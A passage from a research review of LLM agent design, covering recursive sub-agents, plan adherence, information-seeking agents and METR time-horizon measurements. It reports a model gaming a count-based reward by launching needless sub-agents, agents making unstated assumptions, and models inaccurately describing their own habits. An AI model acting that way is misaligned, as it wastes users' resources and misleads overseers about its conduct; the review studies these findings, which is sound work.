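| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Recursion helped only DeepSeek on OOLONG, and the rise in its score to 42.1% may partly reflect better formatting. In an early run without recursion, DeepSeek scored 0 out of 20; it had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi K2 did the task well without recursion and did worse with it.

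Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions. The drop from depth 1 to depth 2 on OOLONG amounts to one question for Kimi K2 and fewer than two for DeepSeek, so chance could explain both. The effect on running time is much clearer. Without recursion, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a hidden phrase. It took 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. The runs did finish, but Wang attributes much of the delay to "endless" sub-calls that checked answers the model already had.

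The tools sub-agents have also matter. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, gave each sub-agent a full set of tools, including file access and the ability to run code. With GPT-5, their system scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions. An earlier paper reported 64.4% for a recursive language model and 71.8% for a single coding agent, also with GPT-5. Lumer and Paul did not test different depths, so their result supports giving sub-agents better tools but is not evidence for using more levels. They also did not measure the exact cost of the GPT-5 runs.

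### More levels and more agents

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the right number of agents for a task depends on how its steps rely on each other. They draw the task as a graph, with an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go wrong without the earlier result. A *bridge edge* is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts. In the rainfall task, converting the file affects the chart only through the finished table, so the arrow from the table to the yearly totals is a bridge edge. Another agent could therefore do the conversion and hand over just the table.

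Yuan and colleagues' system, SAIGE, creates a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. They compared it with a single agent and with three other systems that use sub-agents. On a set of command-line tasks, the single agent solved 76.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the systems with sub-agents solved between 67.5% and 75.5%. On everyday assignments, the single agent scored 53.6 out of 100 and SAIGE scored 71.8. They found that steps in the command-line tasks often depended on much earlier ones, whereas the everyday assignments were easier to split into separate parts.

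They then varied SAIGE's limits on two sets of tasks where splitting had helped:

| Limit | Research score | Research input tokens (millions) | Everyday score | Everyday input tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, depth 1 | 51.2 | 2,578 | 62.5 | 165 |
| 4 agents, depth 1 | 55.2 | 2,745 | 71.8 | 185 |
| 4 agents, depth 2 | 54.9 | 3,102 | 66.4 | 261 |
| 4 agents, depth 3 | 52.2 | 2,993 | 63.2 | 272 |
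| 6 agents, depth 1 | 53.7 | 6,312 | 64.0 | 352 |
| 6 agents, depth 3 | 49.1 | 6,590 | 56.8 | 371 |

Going from two agents to four helped, but six did worse than four and used many more tokens. Allowing greater depth also tended to lower scores. With six agents and depth 3, the research score was below the single agent's 51.5.

Yuan and colleagues found an average of 2.82 bridge edges in the everyday tasks, which would give three or four separable parts and fits the best result at four agents. The experiment is weak evidence about deep recursion in general. The limit on agents includes the first one, so four agents can reach depth 3 only as a chain in which each agent hands work to one other. With the same few agents, a deeper arrangement leaves fewer to work in parallel.

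### Why extra depth can help in theory and hurt in practice

These results are consistent with the theorem that unbounded recursion depth lets a suitable model solve more problems than constant depth. The theorem concerns problems that need many levels of recursion, and it assumes that the model splits them correctly. Counting entries in a long list needs only one level, in which the agent divides the list into pieces, counts each piece and adds the results. Another level takes more time and creates more chances for error, without enabling the agent to solve anything it could not solve with one.

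The cheeseburger task needed more levels because the model could not get from "make a cheeseburger" to individual hand movements in one split. The useful depth therefore depends on the task and on how large a step the model can handle at once. Raising an agent's maximum depth helps only if the agent can recognise when it doesn't need the extra levels.

### Training models to delegate

DeepSeek and Kimi K2 may have used depth 2 badly because nobody had trained them for it. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, tested training as a remedy. Their agent can call a function that starts a new copy of itself with a subtask and returns the result. All copies use the same model, and training rewards each copy for its own work and for delegating well:

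reward = own success + λ × (share of its direct subtasks that succeeded)

The number λ sets how much the success of an agent's subtasks adds to its reward. If λ is 0.4, an agent that completes its task and has half of its subtasks succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Another language model judged the subtasks that the researchers could not check exactly. The researchers also gave each level of the tree equal total weight, so that the many small subtasks at the bottom would not dominate training.

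The formula uses the share of successful subtasks rather than the number. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number in one experiment, each easy subtask added another 0.4 to the reward, even if the parent task did not need it. The model learned to launch more and more sub-agents on unnecessary work, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. This is direct evidence that a badly chosen reward can make a goal tree grow without helping with the assigned task.

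With the share-based reward, or with λ set to zero where the model already delegated enough, the trained recursive agents did better than single agents trained on the same kinds of task:

| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent | Average time on tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, all tasks | 73% | 96% | 36 seconds against 20 |
| Crafting game, hard tasks | 20% | 88% | 180 seconds against 73 |
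| Questions about long transcripts (average score) | 0.203 | 0.320 | 13 seconds against 175 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 13 seconds against 233 |

In the crafting game, the agent makes an item from other items, which it may have to make first. The hard tasks have seven to nine levels of ingredients. Training covered only tasks with four to six levels and allowed a recursion depth of at most 6, yet the agent recursed up to 10 levels deep in the evaluation. Repeated attempts did not close the gap for the single agent, which solved 48% of the hard tasks even with 25 tries at each.

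This is the strongest evidence that a language model can benefit from many levels of splitting. But the crafting game suits recursion unusually well, because every subtask looks like a smaller version of the original and the game can check whether each one succeeded. In the rainfall task, by contrast, identifying a file format and installing a library require different skills. Gandhi and colleagues point out that most of their subtasks resembled the parent task, and that they trained a separate agent for each domain.

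The results on long transcripts partly agree with Wang's. The recursive agent could use two levels of agents below the first, but nearly all its successful runs used one. It seems to have learned in training not to use the second level when one was enough. In web research, the tasks that only the recursive agent solved had an average depth of 4, the maximum allowed, so a higher limit might have helped there. On the web tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent used about 28 times as many tokens as the single agent. On an easier test, finding one relevant e-mail, the single agent eventually did just as well.

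The experiment compared recursive agents with single agents. It did not compare agents trained with one level of delegation to agents trained with several, so it did not isolate the benefit of depth. Training can clearly make delegation useful, but only the crafting game, with its built-in levels, gives good reason to think that the deeper levels were responsible for the gains.

### Limits on depth

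Researchers and developers usually stop agents from delegating indefinitely. Yuan and colleagues set a default of one level and four agents for every system they tested, partly to "prevent unbounded agent proliferation". Lumer and Paul allow three levels by default, also to prevent unlimited growth. Gandhi and colleagues used limits between 2 and 12, depending on the test, and gave each agent a fixed number of steps.

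A depth limit alone does not keep a tree small. Lumer and Paul's system can start thousands of sub-agents at once because the first agent writes a program that launches them. To limit the total work, a harness also needs a cap on the number of agents, steps or tokens.

These limits protect users from runaway costs, but they hide how an unrestricted agent would behave. An experiment with a maximum depth of 3 cannot show whether the agent would have stopped at depth 4 or continued until its budget ran out.

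### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

An agent's actions may differ from its written goal tree. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked each of three language models to write a plan, then gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the steps the program could score, in the declared order. Extra actions between steps did not count against the agent.

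Depending on the model, agents kept to the plan in 22% to 27% of runs on household tasks, 12% to 25% on software repairs, 28% to 45% on one set of web tasks and 42% to 68% on another. They kept to longer plans much less often. On household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

The exact percentages are uncertain because, on 100 household runs, the program agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with each other. Departing from a plan can also be the right choice, as it was when the rainfall file would not open.

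Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce a plan's structure. One divides a task into subgoals and hands them to workers in order. With DeepSeek-V4, it completed 84% of household tasks, while a ReAct agent that had a plan in its context completed 48%. An executor that tried several plans and chose the best run reached 92%, but it also had more attempts. The gains were smaller in software repair, where the subgoal executor raised the success rate from 36% to 44%. The subgoal executor made almost no difference on the harder set of web tasks.

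A system that enforces a plan may still be enforcing a bad one. In the household tasks, the executor with subgoals finished every planned step in 37% of runs but completed the task in 84%. At least 47% of runs therefore succeeded with part of the plan undone, which suggests that many of the plans contained unnecessary steps. A detailed goal tree may be a sign that the model has split the task too much rather than that the task is complicated.

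### Four ways a split can fail

A language model may split a task into the wrong parts by leaving out something essential, including unnecessary work, or dividing steps that belong together. ReCAP leaves all these decisions to the model and has no outside verifier. Yuan and colleagues compared predicted bridge edges with the ones they identified after the run. Avoiding false splits was more closely linked to good results than finding every possible split. They measured results as task score divided by token use, so the extra tokens used by unnecessary agents account for some of this link.

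A subtask can fail because its agent lacks context that the parent has, or because the parent gets too little back. In one of Wang's runs at depth 2, the task was to find "special magic numbers" hidden in a text, but DeepSeek returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The model had lost the connection to the text it was supposed to search. ReCAP's success rate on the cheeseburger task fell from 80% to 55% when the harness left out the earlier reasoning on returning to a parent task. When Yuan and colleagues stopped SAIGE's agents from looking up each other's results on demand, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2.

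Each subtask may make sense on its own but depend on decisions made in another, as in Sussman's block problem. In one command-line task, agents had to build the game Doom for a simulated computer. The right build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the split left out this dependency. As a result, neither agent could finish its assigned work: one kept changing settings that were not the problem, while the other kept testing the result and asking for a new build. More detailed subtasks would not have helped unless an agent had also learned about the memory layout.

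An agent with no stopping rule may continue after it has the answer, or keep retrying when it cannot make progress. In another of Wang's runs at depth 2, DeepSeek had to determine whether one label was more common than another. It spent more than 12 minutes labelling entries, counting them and comparing the totals, and still did not give its answer in the required form. A time or token limit would have ended the run sooner, but the agent would still have needed a way to detect that it had finished.

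## Experiments on finding and filling gaps in knowledge

Half of the subgoals in the rainfall task came from things the agent learned along the way. To fill a gap in its knowledge, an agent has to notice that something is missing, choose a source, judge the answer, and turn it into a useful subtask. It can fail at any step. It may miss that the file uses inches, search the web for something only the user knows, believe a page that names the wrong converter, or run the right converter on the wrong file.

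### What agents do when information is missing

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each. The agents could search the web, run code and question a simulated user, who knew facts missing from the opening request. Another language model read each run, looked for the first missing fact that could have changed the result, and classified the agent's first response to it.

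Suppose the rainfall user has not said whether a year starts in January or, as hydrologists often count, in October. The five possible responses would look like this:

| Response | What the rainfall agent would do |
|---|---|
| Ask and wait | Ask which kind of year the user means before adding anything up |
| Answer and ask | Draw the chart by calendar year and ask whether that is right |
| Assume openly | Draw the chart and state that it uses calendar years |
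| Assume silently | Draw the chart by calendar year without mentioning it |
| Omit | Leave out the yearly totals without explaining why |

Across 14 of the models, agents openly made an assumption in an average of 35.5% of the cases where something necessary was missing, and gave one of the other four responses in the rest. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often made assumptions without stating them. An unstated assumption can cost the user money. Song and colleagues point out that someone who relies on public transport might book a room before discovering that the travel plan requires a car.

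Agents can sometimes avoid asking a clarifying question by covering several possibilities in their answer. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use, GPT gave instructions for several devices, while Claude asked which device it was.

An agent that makes an assumption without stating it may have missed the gap in its knowledge, or may have noticed the gap and not mentioned it. These cases look the same in the record of a run but need different remedies, because telling an agent to state its assumptions helps only with gaps it has noticed. Instructions can make agents ask more questions, though an agent that asks because it was told to may still ask about the wrong thing. When Song and colleagues told two Gemma 4 models to ask questions both before and after their first answer, the share of runs in which they did so rose from about 6% to 53% for one model and 62% for the other.

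The classifications are somewhat uncertain. The judging model's labels matched the majority label from three human annotators 84% of the time, but pairs of annotators agreed only 63% of the time. The broad differences between model families are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Whether models know what they do not know

Song and colleagues asked 14 models how they handle gaps in their knowledge and found that the replies didn't match the models' behavior. In 62.1% of replies, the models said they typically make assumptions openly, compared with 35.5% in practice. In 91.4%, they said they ask questions both before and after their first answer, but they did so in only 15.9% of runs.

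Across all 23 kinds of behaviour in the study, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. However, the answers matched the behaviour of the other models almost as often, 48.7% of the time.

That experiment tested models' knowledge of their own habits. Unanswerable questions test more directly whether models can recognise the limits of their information. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models' accuracy at recognising such questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3% as they made more searches. One likely reason is that a search engine nearly always returns something, and a page on a related subject can look like an answer. A web search also lacks the guarantee of completeness that let the planner XII stop looking.

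### InfoSeeker tests its assumptions before planning

An agent can also be wrong about what its own actions do. Suppose a robot arm is miscalibrated, so that every movement ends a fixed distance from its target. An ordinary agent misses, makes a new plan based on the same false belief about its commands, and misses again.

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, designed an agent called InfoSeeker for such cases. It works in rounds:

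1. The model reviews what has happened and proposes actions that would test its assumptions, such as moving the arm to several positions and recording where it ends up.
2. The harness carries out these tests.
3. The model summarises what it has learned, for example that every movement ends one unit too far to the right.
4. The model uses the summary to write a plan for the actual task, and the harness runs it.
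5. If the plan fails, a new round begins, until the agent reaches a limit on its actions.

Fang and Ke compared InfoSeeker with four other methods, including ReAct, on tasks where something was hidden or did not work as expected. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed within 100 actions. "Best other" is the highest score among those four.

| Task and hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
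|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, movements are off by a fixed distance | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot navigation, commands are reversed | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixing paint, container is dirty | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Mixing paint, tubes have wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Building one stack of blocks, inventory is unknown | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Building several stacks, inventory is unknown | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

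The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points matches a single result, for the robot arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was 10 points. InfoSeeker did worse than the best other method at building several stacks, perhaps because the plan's length was a bigger problem there than the unknown inventory.

On the task with one stack, Fang and Ke also told the other methods that the environment might be uncertain. The best of them still completed only 28% of tasks with the hidden problem, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. The agents needed a separate step for investigating a possible gap, not just a warning that it might exist.

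A further experiment on this task removed parts of InfoSeeker. The planner alone reached 42% after 310 actions, and adding the tests raised this to 82%. Adding the summaries as well lowered it to 72% but cut the number of actions by about half, to 135. The tests took extra actions, but they saved more by preventing failed plans.

The benefit nearly disappeared on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents look up flights, hotels and restaurants and plan a trip. InfoSeeker produced an acceptable plan for 6.11% of the trips, and the best other methods did so for 5.56%. These percentages correspond to 11 and 10 successes out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set. InfoSeeker did detect one kind of gap that the others missed, when it tried to clarify whether "Washington" meant the state or the city.

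### ATLAS searches again when a check fails

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) had more success on TravelPlanner with a system that uses failed checks to decide what to look up. The system treats each trip as a *constraint satisfaction problem* ⟨X, D, C⟩. X is the set of decisions, such as where to have lunch on the first day. D contains the options found so far for each decision. C is the set of constraints, which come from the user (a budget), from search results (a hotel's minimum stay) and from common sense (the trip should end where it began).

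One language model agent searches for options and another lists the constraints. A planner then proposes a trip, and a checker gives one of three verdicts:

- *Valid*: the plan satisfies every constraint, so ATLAS returns it.
- *Invalid*: the plan breaks a constraint, so the planner tries again with the checker's comments.
- *Unsatisfiable*: no plan can work with the options found so far, so another agent, the search advisor, works out what information is missing and requests a new search.

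In one example, the user needs a private room in accommodation that accepts young children, and none of the options in the chosen cities offers both. The search advisor identifies this problem and suggests looking in a different city, which becomes a new subtask.

The verdict "unsatisfiable" applies only to the options in D, so a new search can change it. For a classical planner with a complete list of options, the same verdict would be a reason to stop. ATLAS's checker is a language model, so it may also label a problem unsatisfiable when D already contains a solution.

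Choi and colleagues measured the effect of each part with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 180 validation trips:

| Version of the system | Trips that met every constraint |
|---|---|
| Search once, then plan | 20.6% |
| Add one round of checking and revision | 29.4% |
| Add three rounds of checking and revision | 31.1% |
| Add new searches after an "unsatisfiable" verdict | 44.4% |

Further rounds of checking did not help, because a planner cannot repair a plan if the hotel or flight it needs is missing from its options. More elaborate planning without better searches did not help either. One such method met every constraint on only 12.2% of trips, compared with 23.3% for the best other system. On a larger set of 1,000 trips, ATLAS scored 35.0% and the best other system scored 22.7%.

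These scores cannot show whether ATLAS is better than InfoSeeker. The ReAct agent scored 20.6% in this comparison and 5.56% in the InfoSeeker experiment, so the two test set-ups were not equally hard for the same method.

Choi and colleagues also connected ATLAS to live web search and, after each plan, told it which constraints it had broken. After three turns, ATLAS met every constraint on 83.9% of trips, up from 26.1% at first. ReAct reached 58.9%, and a single agent without separate roles reached 27.2%. Because the feedback identified the broken constraints, the result mainly shows that ATLAS was better than the other two systems at acting on known problems.

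### EviSeek lists the evidence it needs

InfoSeeker and ATLAS look for gaps in the agent's knowledge as they work, while EviSeek first identifies what the agent would need to observe to answer the question. *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this method in simulated rooms where an agent can move its camera or handle objects. To answer a question about what order objects can be stacked in, the agent may have to build the stack and see whether it stays up.

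EviSeek first turns the question into a list of *evidence demands*, each describing something the agent could observe. A demand must not assume a particular answer. In the rainfall task, a demand could be "find out which unit the file uses" but not "confirm that the file uses millimetres". EviSeek then creates subtasks, each serving one demand. After each action, the model decides whether to keep the new observation on an "evidence board" with its subtask and demand. EviSeek bases the final answer on the board rather than the whole history.

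The main test had 3,436 questions and allowed up to 30 actions for each:

| System | Correct with Qwen3-VL-32B | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One image and no actions | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary agent | 45.6% | 55.7% |
| EviSeek | 52.7% | 59.3% |

EviSeek also used 45% fewer tokens than the ordinary agent with Qwen and 14% fewer with Gemini. When Li and colleagues removed the evidence demands, which state what each subtask should find out, Qwen still split the question into subtasks, but its score fell to 46.6% and it lost most of its lead over the ordinary agent.

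A model with a good list of evidence can still misinterpret what it sees. On questions that required comparing measurements, EviSeek scored lower than the ordinary agent with both Qwen (33.5% versus 42.0%) and Gemini (44.5% versus 52.7%).

The three systems create and end their information-gathering subtasks differently:

| System | What leads to a subtask | What ends the search |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSeeker | An assumption the model wants to test | Success or a limit on actions |
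| ATLAS | A verdict that the known options cannot work | A valid plan or a limit on searches |
| EviSeek | An item on the list of evidence | The end of the list or a limit on actions |

In EviSeek's main test, the list of subtasks stayed fixed after the first step, and the agent could close a subtask without finding the evidence. InfoSeeker and ATLAS can add new searches after each failure, and only their limits guarantee that they stop. None of the three calculates whether the next search is worth running.

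### When another query is worth its cost

Decision theory has a rule for this, called the *value of information*. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, U(a | y) is its expected payoff after the agent has received answer y, and c is the cost of the query, the net value of the query is:

E_y[max_a U(a | y)] − max_a U(a) − c

The first term is the average payoff if the agent picks the best action after each possible answer. The second is the payoff of the best action without asking. A query is worth making if the result is positive.

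Suppose the rainfall chart is worth 10 points and each query subtracts 1. Without a query, the agent has a 60% chance of success, so the expected value is 10 × 0.60 = 6. A query that raises the chance to 95% brings this to 9.5, or 8.5 after subtracting the point, a net gain of 2.5. A second query that raises the chance from 95% to 97% adds only 0.2 and subtracts 1, so the agent should make only the first. In this example, a query is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

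A search helps only if its answer can change what the agent does. Suppose a file has a 60% chance of being in format A and a 40% chance of being in format B, and the agent has time for only one converter. Without a search, it picks A and succeeds 60% of the time. If a search identifies the right format 95% of the time, the agent should follow the answer and will succeed 95% of the time. But if the search is right only 60% of the time, an answer of "B" leaves both formats equally likely. The agent can do no better than pick A as before, so the search doesn't help even if it uses no time or compute.

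An agent that evaluates one query at a time can stop searching too early. Suppose it must learn the name of the format before it can search for a converter, and the name alone does not improve its chances. Judged alone, the first search appears only to lower the expected score by 1. But both searches together raise the chance of success to 95%, so the expected score is 7.5 instead of 6, even after subtracting 2 for the searches. Such chains are common when one answer leads to the next subtask, so an agent needs to estimate the value of a whole branch of the goal tree as well as of its first step.

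### MINT asks only when the answer matters

*MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to asking a person questions. Suppose a robot encounters an unfamiliar object and does not know whether touching it would help or harm. MINT keeps a set of possible properties for the object and estimates how much the payoff of the best action varies across them. If the variation is below a threshold, the robot carries on without asking. Otherwise, MINT builds a tree of yes-or-no questions in which each answer rules out some possibilities.

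Even a large variation in the object's possible value does not justify a question if the answer would not change the robot's plan. For example, the robot might do best to pick up the object whether it is worth 5 or 50. Before MINT chooses a question, it therefore has a language model merge branches that lead to the same best action.

In grid puzzles, modified Atari games and a simulated search-and-rescue task, MINT came close to expert performance with one to three questions per unknown object. But it could estimate well how much an answer would help because it had trained in these environments with the objects' true properties visible. The rainfall agent has no such training on unfamiliar weather loggers, so it would have to guess.

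### Searching too little and too long

An agent that misjudges its chance of success can search too little or too much. If its chance is 60% but it believes it is 95%, it will think a search could add at most 0.5 to the value of the task, so it will skip a search that would have gained 2.5. If its chance is 95% but it still believes it is 60% after every search, it will keep expecting the next search to be worthwhile. After ten searches, it will have spent as much as the task is worth.

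The robot arm experiment is a clear case of agents searching too little. With Gemini, the method that did best in the ordinary version completed every task there, but only 6% once the arm was badly calibrated. A few test movements would have revealed the error. InfoSeeker completed 80% with the same model, so the other agents had failed partly because they did not investigate.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* documents the opposite problem, in which models search more than they need to. On average, models made 0.620 searches per question, about 70% more than the 0.364 that would have been enough. Accuracy rose until around seven searches and then fell, while the number of tokens used per correct answer rose from 722 to more than 9,000.

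The 70% figure probably overstates the waste. The researchers found the best stopping point by cutting each sequence of searches short and checking when the model first had the correct answer. An agent cannot do this during a task, and an extra search to confirm a correct answer may be reasonable. The excess also amounts to only about one search for every four questions. The fall in accuracy after seven searches is better evidence that extra searches do harm.

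A common rule is to stop searching once the model's self-reported confidence is high enough. The ordinary agent in the EviSeek experiment, for example, answers once its self-reported confidence is at least 0.80. Even if that number is accurate, the rule ignores how much the task is worth. At 80% confidence, another search could add at most 2 to a task worth 10, which might justify a penalty of 1 for searching, but it could add at most 0.4 to a task worth 2, which would not.

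### False answers as premises

An agent that stops searching at the right time may still have accepted a false answer. In the rainfall task, four later subgoals depended on what the search found about the file's format: converting the file, getting the converter, running it, and installing the library it needed. If the web page had named the wrong type of logger, all four would have been based on a mistake. The agent might still have completed them all if the wrong converter had produced a table of plausible but incorrect figures. Checks on individual subtasks would not have caught the error, because each subtask would have worked as intended.

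The paint experiment shows how hard it is for an agent to doubt information it would normally trust. InfoSeeker completed about 80% of the tasks when the container was dirty, but when the tubes had the wrong labels, it completed 14% with Gemini and 36% with GPT-4o. Fang and Ke also report that InfoSeeker's summaries sometimes contained misleading conclusions, which then affected the next plan, so an agent can create a false premise even from accurate observations.

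More information can also lead to worse answers. In a test of navigation through simulated buildings, a model scored 53.8 for correctness when it answered without seeing anything, but an ordinary agent with the same model scored 40.1 after exploring the building. The navigation version of EviSeek scored 63.1, so exploration could help if the agent had a clear idea of what to look for. In the main EviSeek test, fewer answers were wrong overall, but in a larger share of the wrong ones, the agent had relevant evidence in view and still drew the wrong conclusion.

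An agent can protect itself by testing an answer before building on it. The rainfall agent could compare one of its yearly totals with a published figure, which would expose a wrong unit or a bad conversion. Checking a second website helps less if it copied the first. Recording where each premise came from also helps. EviSeek links every observation it keeps to a subtask and a demand, and a similar record could show which subtasks to redo when an answer turns out to be false. Li and colleagues used the links to organise the evidence for the final answer, so their experiment does not test this kind of repair.

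### Whether what an agent learns lasts

If an agent forgets what it learned, it has to repeat the same searches and subtasks. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, introduced a widely copied remedy called a *skill library*. When the agent completes a task, it saves the program that worked, along with a description. It can look up the program later and use it as part of a larger one, much as Soar reuses the rules it learns through chunking.

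A saved skill works only as long as its actions keep having the same effects. Fang and Ke note that agents which learn from past runs typically assume they will. If a robot's left and right commands were swapped, a saved route would send it the wrong way. The agent would have to test the skill again, or at least notice when it fails.

Examples of successful behaviour may not be enough to teach an agent to investigate. Fang and Ke gave an ordinary planner records of successful InfoSeeker runs on the paint task, which showed how InfoSeeker had tested its assumptions. The planner's performance improved only slightly, much less than it would have with an explicit instruction to run such tests itself.

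Training also had little effect in an experiment by Song and colleagues. They trained Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, whose habits differed most from Gemma's, and tested it on new tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, Gemma's similarity to Claude was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterwards, depending on the method. The training was brief and used only one small model, so longer training might do more.

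Memory within a task has a clearer benefit. Li and colleagues took EviSeek's completed explorations and changed only what the model could see when it answered. Qwen answered 52.7% of the questions correctly with the evidence board, 47.6% with the full text history but only the most recent images, and 47.4% with images taken at regular intervals. The agent's observations were the same in every case, so the difference came from which ones it kept.

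ATLAS keeps the options it has found when a user changes the request, and searches again only if those options are no longer enough. When the user added two more sets of constraints during a conversation, ATLAS met every constraint on 32% to 34% of trips, compared with 15% to 17% for ReAct. This comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because ATLAS also checked its plans and ran additional searches.

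Both experiments tested memory within a single question or conversation. A skill library has to work across tasks, so the agent must also recognise when an old solution applies and whether it is still correct. InfoSeeker does not attempt such reuse even between rounds. In its published algorithm, the agent clears its record before running each plan and does not pass on the earlier summary. Clearing the record removes old mistakes that might lead to new ones through self-conditioning, but the agent may then have to rediscover how its own arm moves.

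## Measurements of long tasks in test suites and inside companies

Most of the experiments so far used short tasks, so they provide little evidence of how an agent handles a day's work. Researchers outside the AI companies study this by timing people on tasks and giving agents the same tasks. The companies have begun to count how often agents finish work assigned by the companies' own staff. The two groups' results differ widely, partly because they measure the length of a task differently.

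### How METR measures a time horizon

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced the best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of software and research problems and on 66 new, shorter tasks. It then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to their successes and failures.

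The curve gives the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. A larger b means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If b is 0.5, success falls more gradually, and the same 50% horizon gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

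A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or take all night, so the figure does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

### How precise the horizons are

Measured horizons have grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and without tasks that it reliably fails, the upper end of the curve is mostly guesswork.

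METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite called Time Horizon 1.1, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

The human times are uncertain too. METR takes the average time of the successful human attempts at each task and treats it as exact. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, for tasks that only a few people tried, and for tasks where METR had to estimate the time because nobody succeeded. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere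 from about 5 to 28 hours.

It makes sense that the doubling time holds up better, because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every model's horizon without changing the growth from one model to the next. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error depended on task length, for instance if METR had recruited stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

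A doubling may also reflect different gains in ability at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

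### Tasks without quick feedback

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment than on coding.

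METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored them. According to a secondhand account in Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of the evaluations useful. They design evaluations for a living, so their standard may have been high. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR (2026) had used a similar test that September in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which included a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated and a contest to train a small language model quickly. An agent in the contest can time each change and keep the ones that speed up training, but an agent rating an argument gets no such feedback while it works.

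One likely reason for the gap is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new research direction.

Choosing a subgoal is often more like rating an argument than like the training contest. The rainfall agent got an error message when its converter failed, but if asking the town for a spreadsheet would have been better, the agent might have found that out only after hours of work.

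Suppose half of the subgoals an agent thinks of would help, and it judges 70% of them correctly, whether they help or not. Then 70% of the subgoals it adopts will help. If it has to build five of them on top of one another, all five will help only about 17% of the time. With a test that is right 99% of the time, the figure would be 95%. A model can therefore be excellent at carrying out subtasks and still build a poor goal tree if it has no reliable way to tell which subtasks are worth doing.

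### Testing a constant failure rate

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

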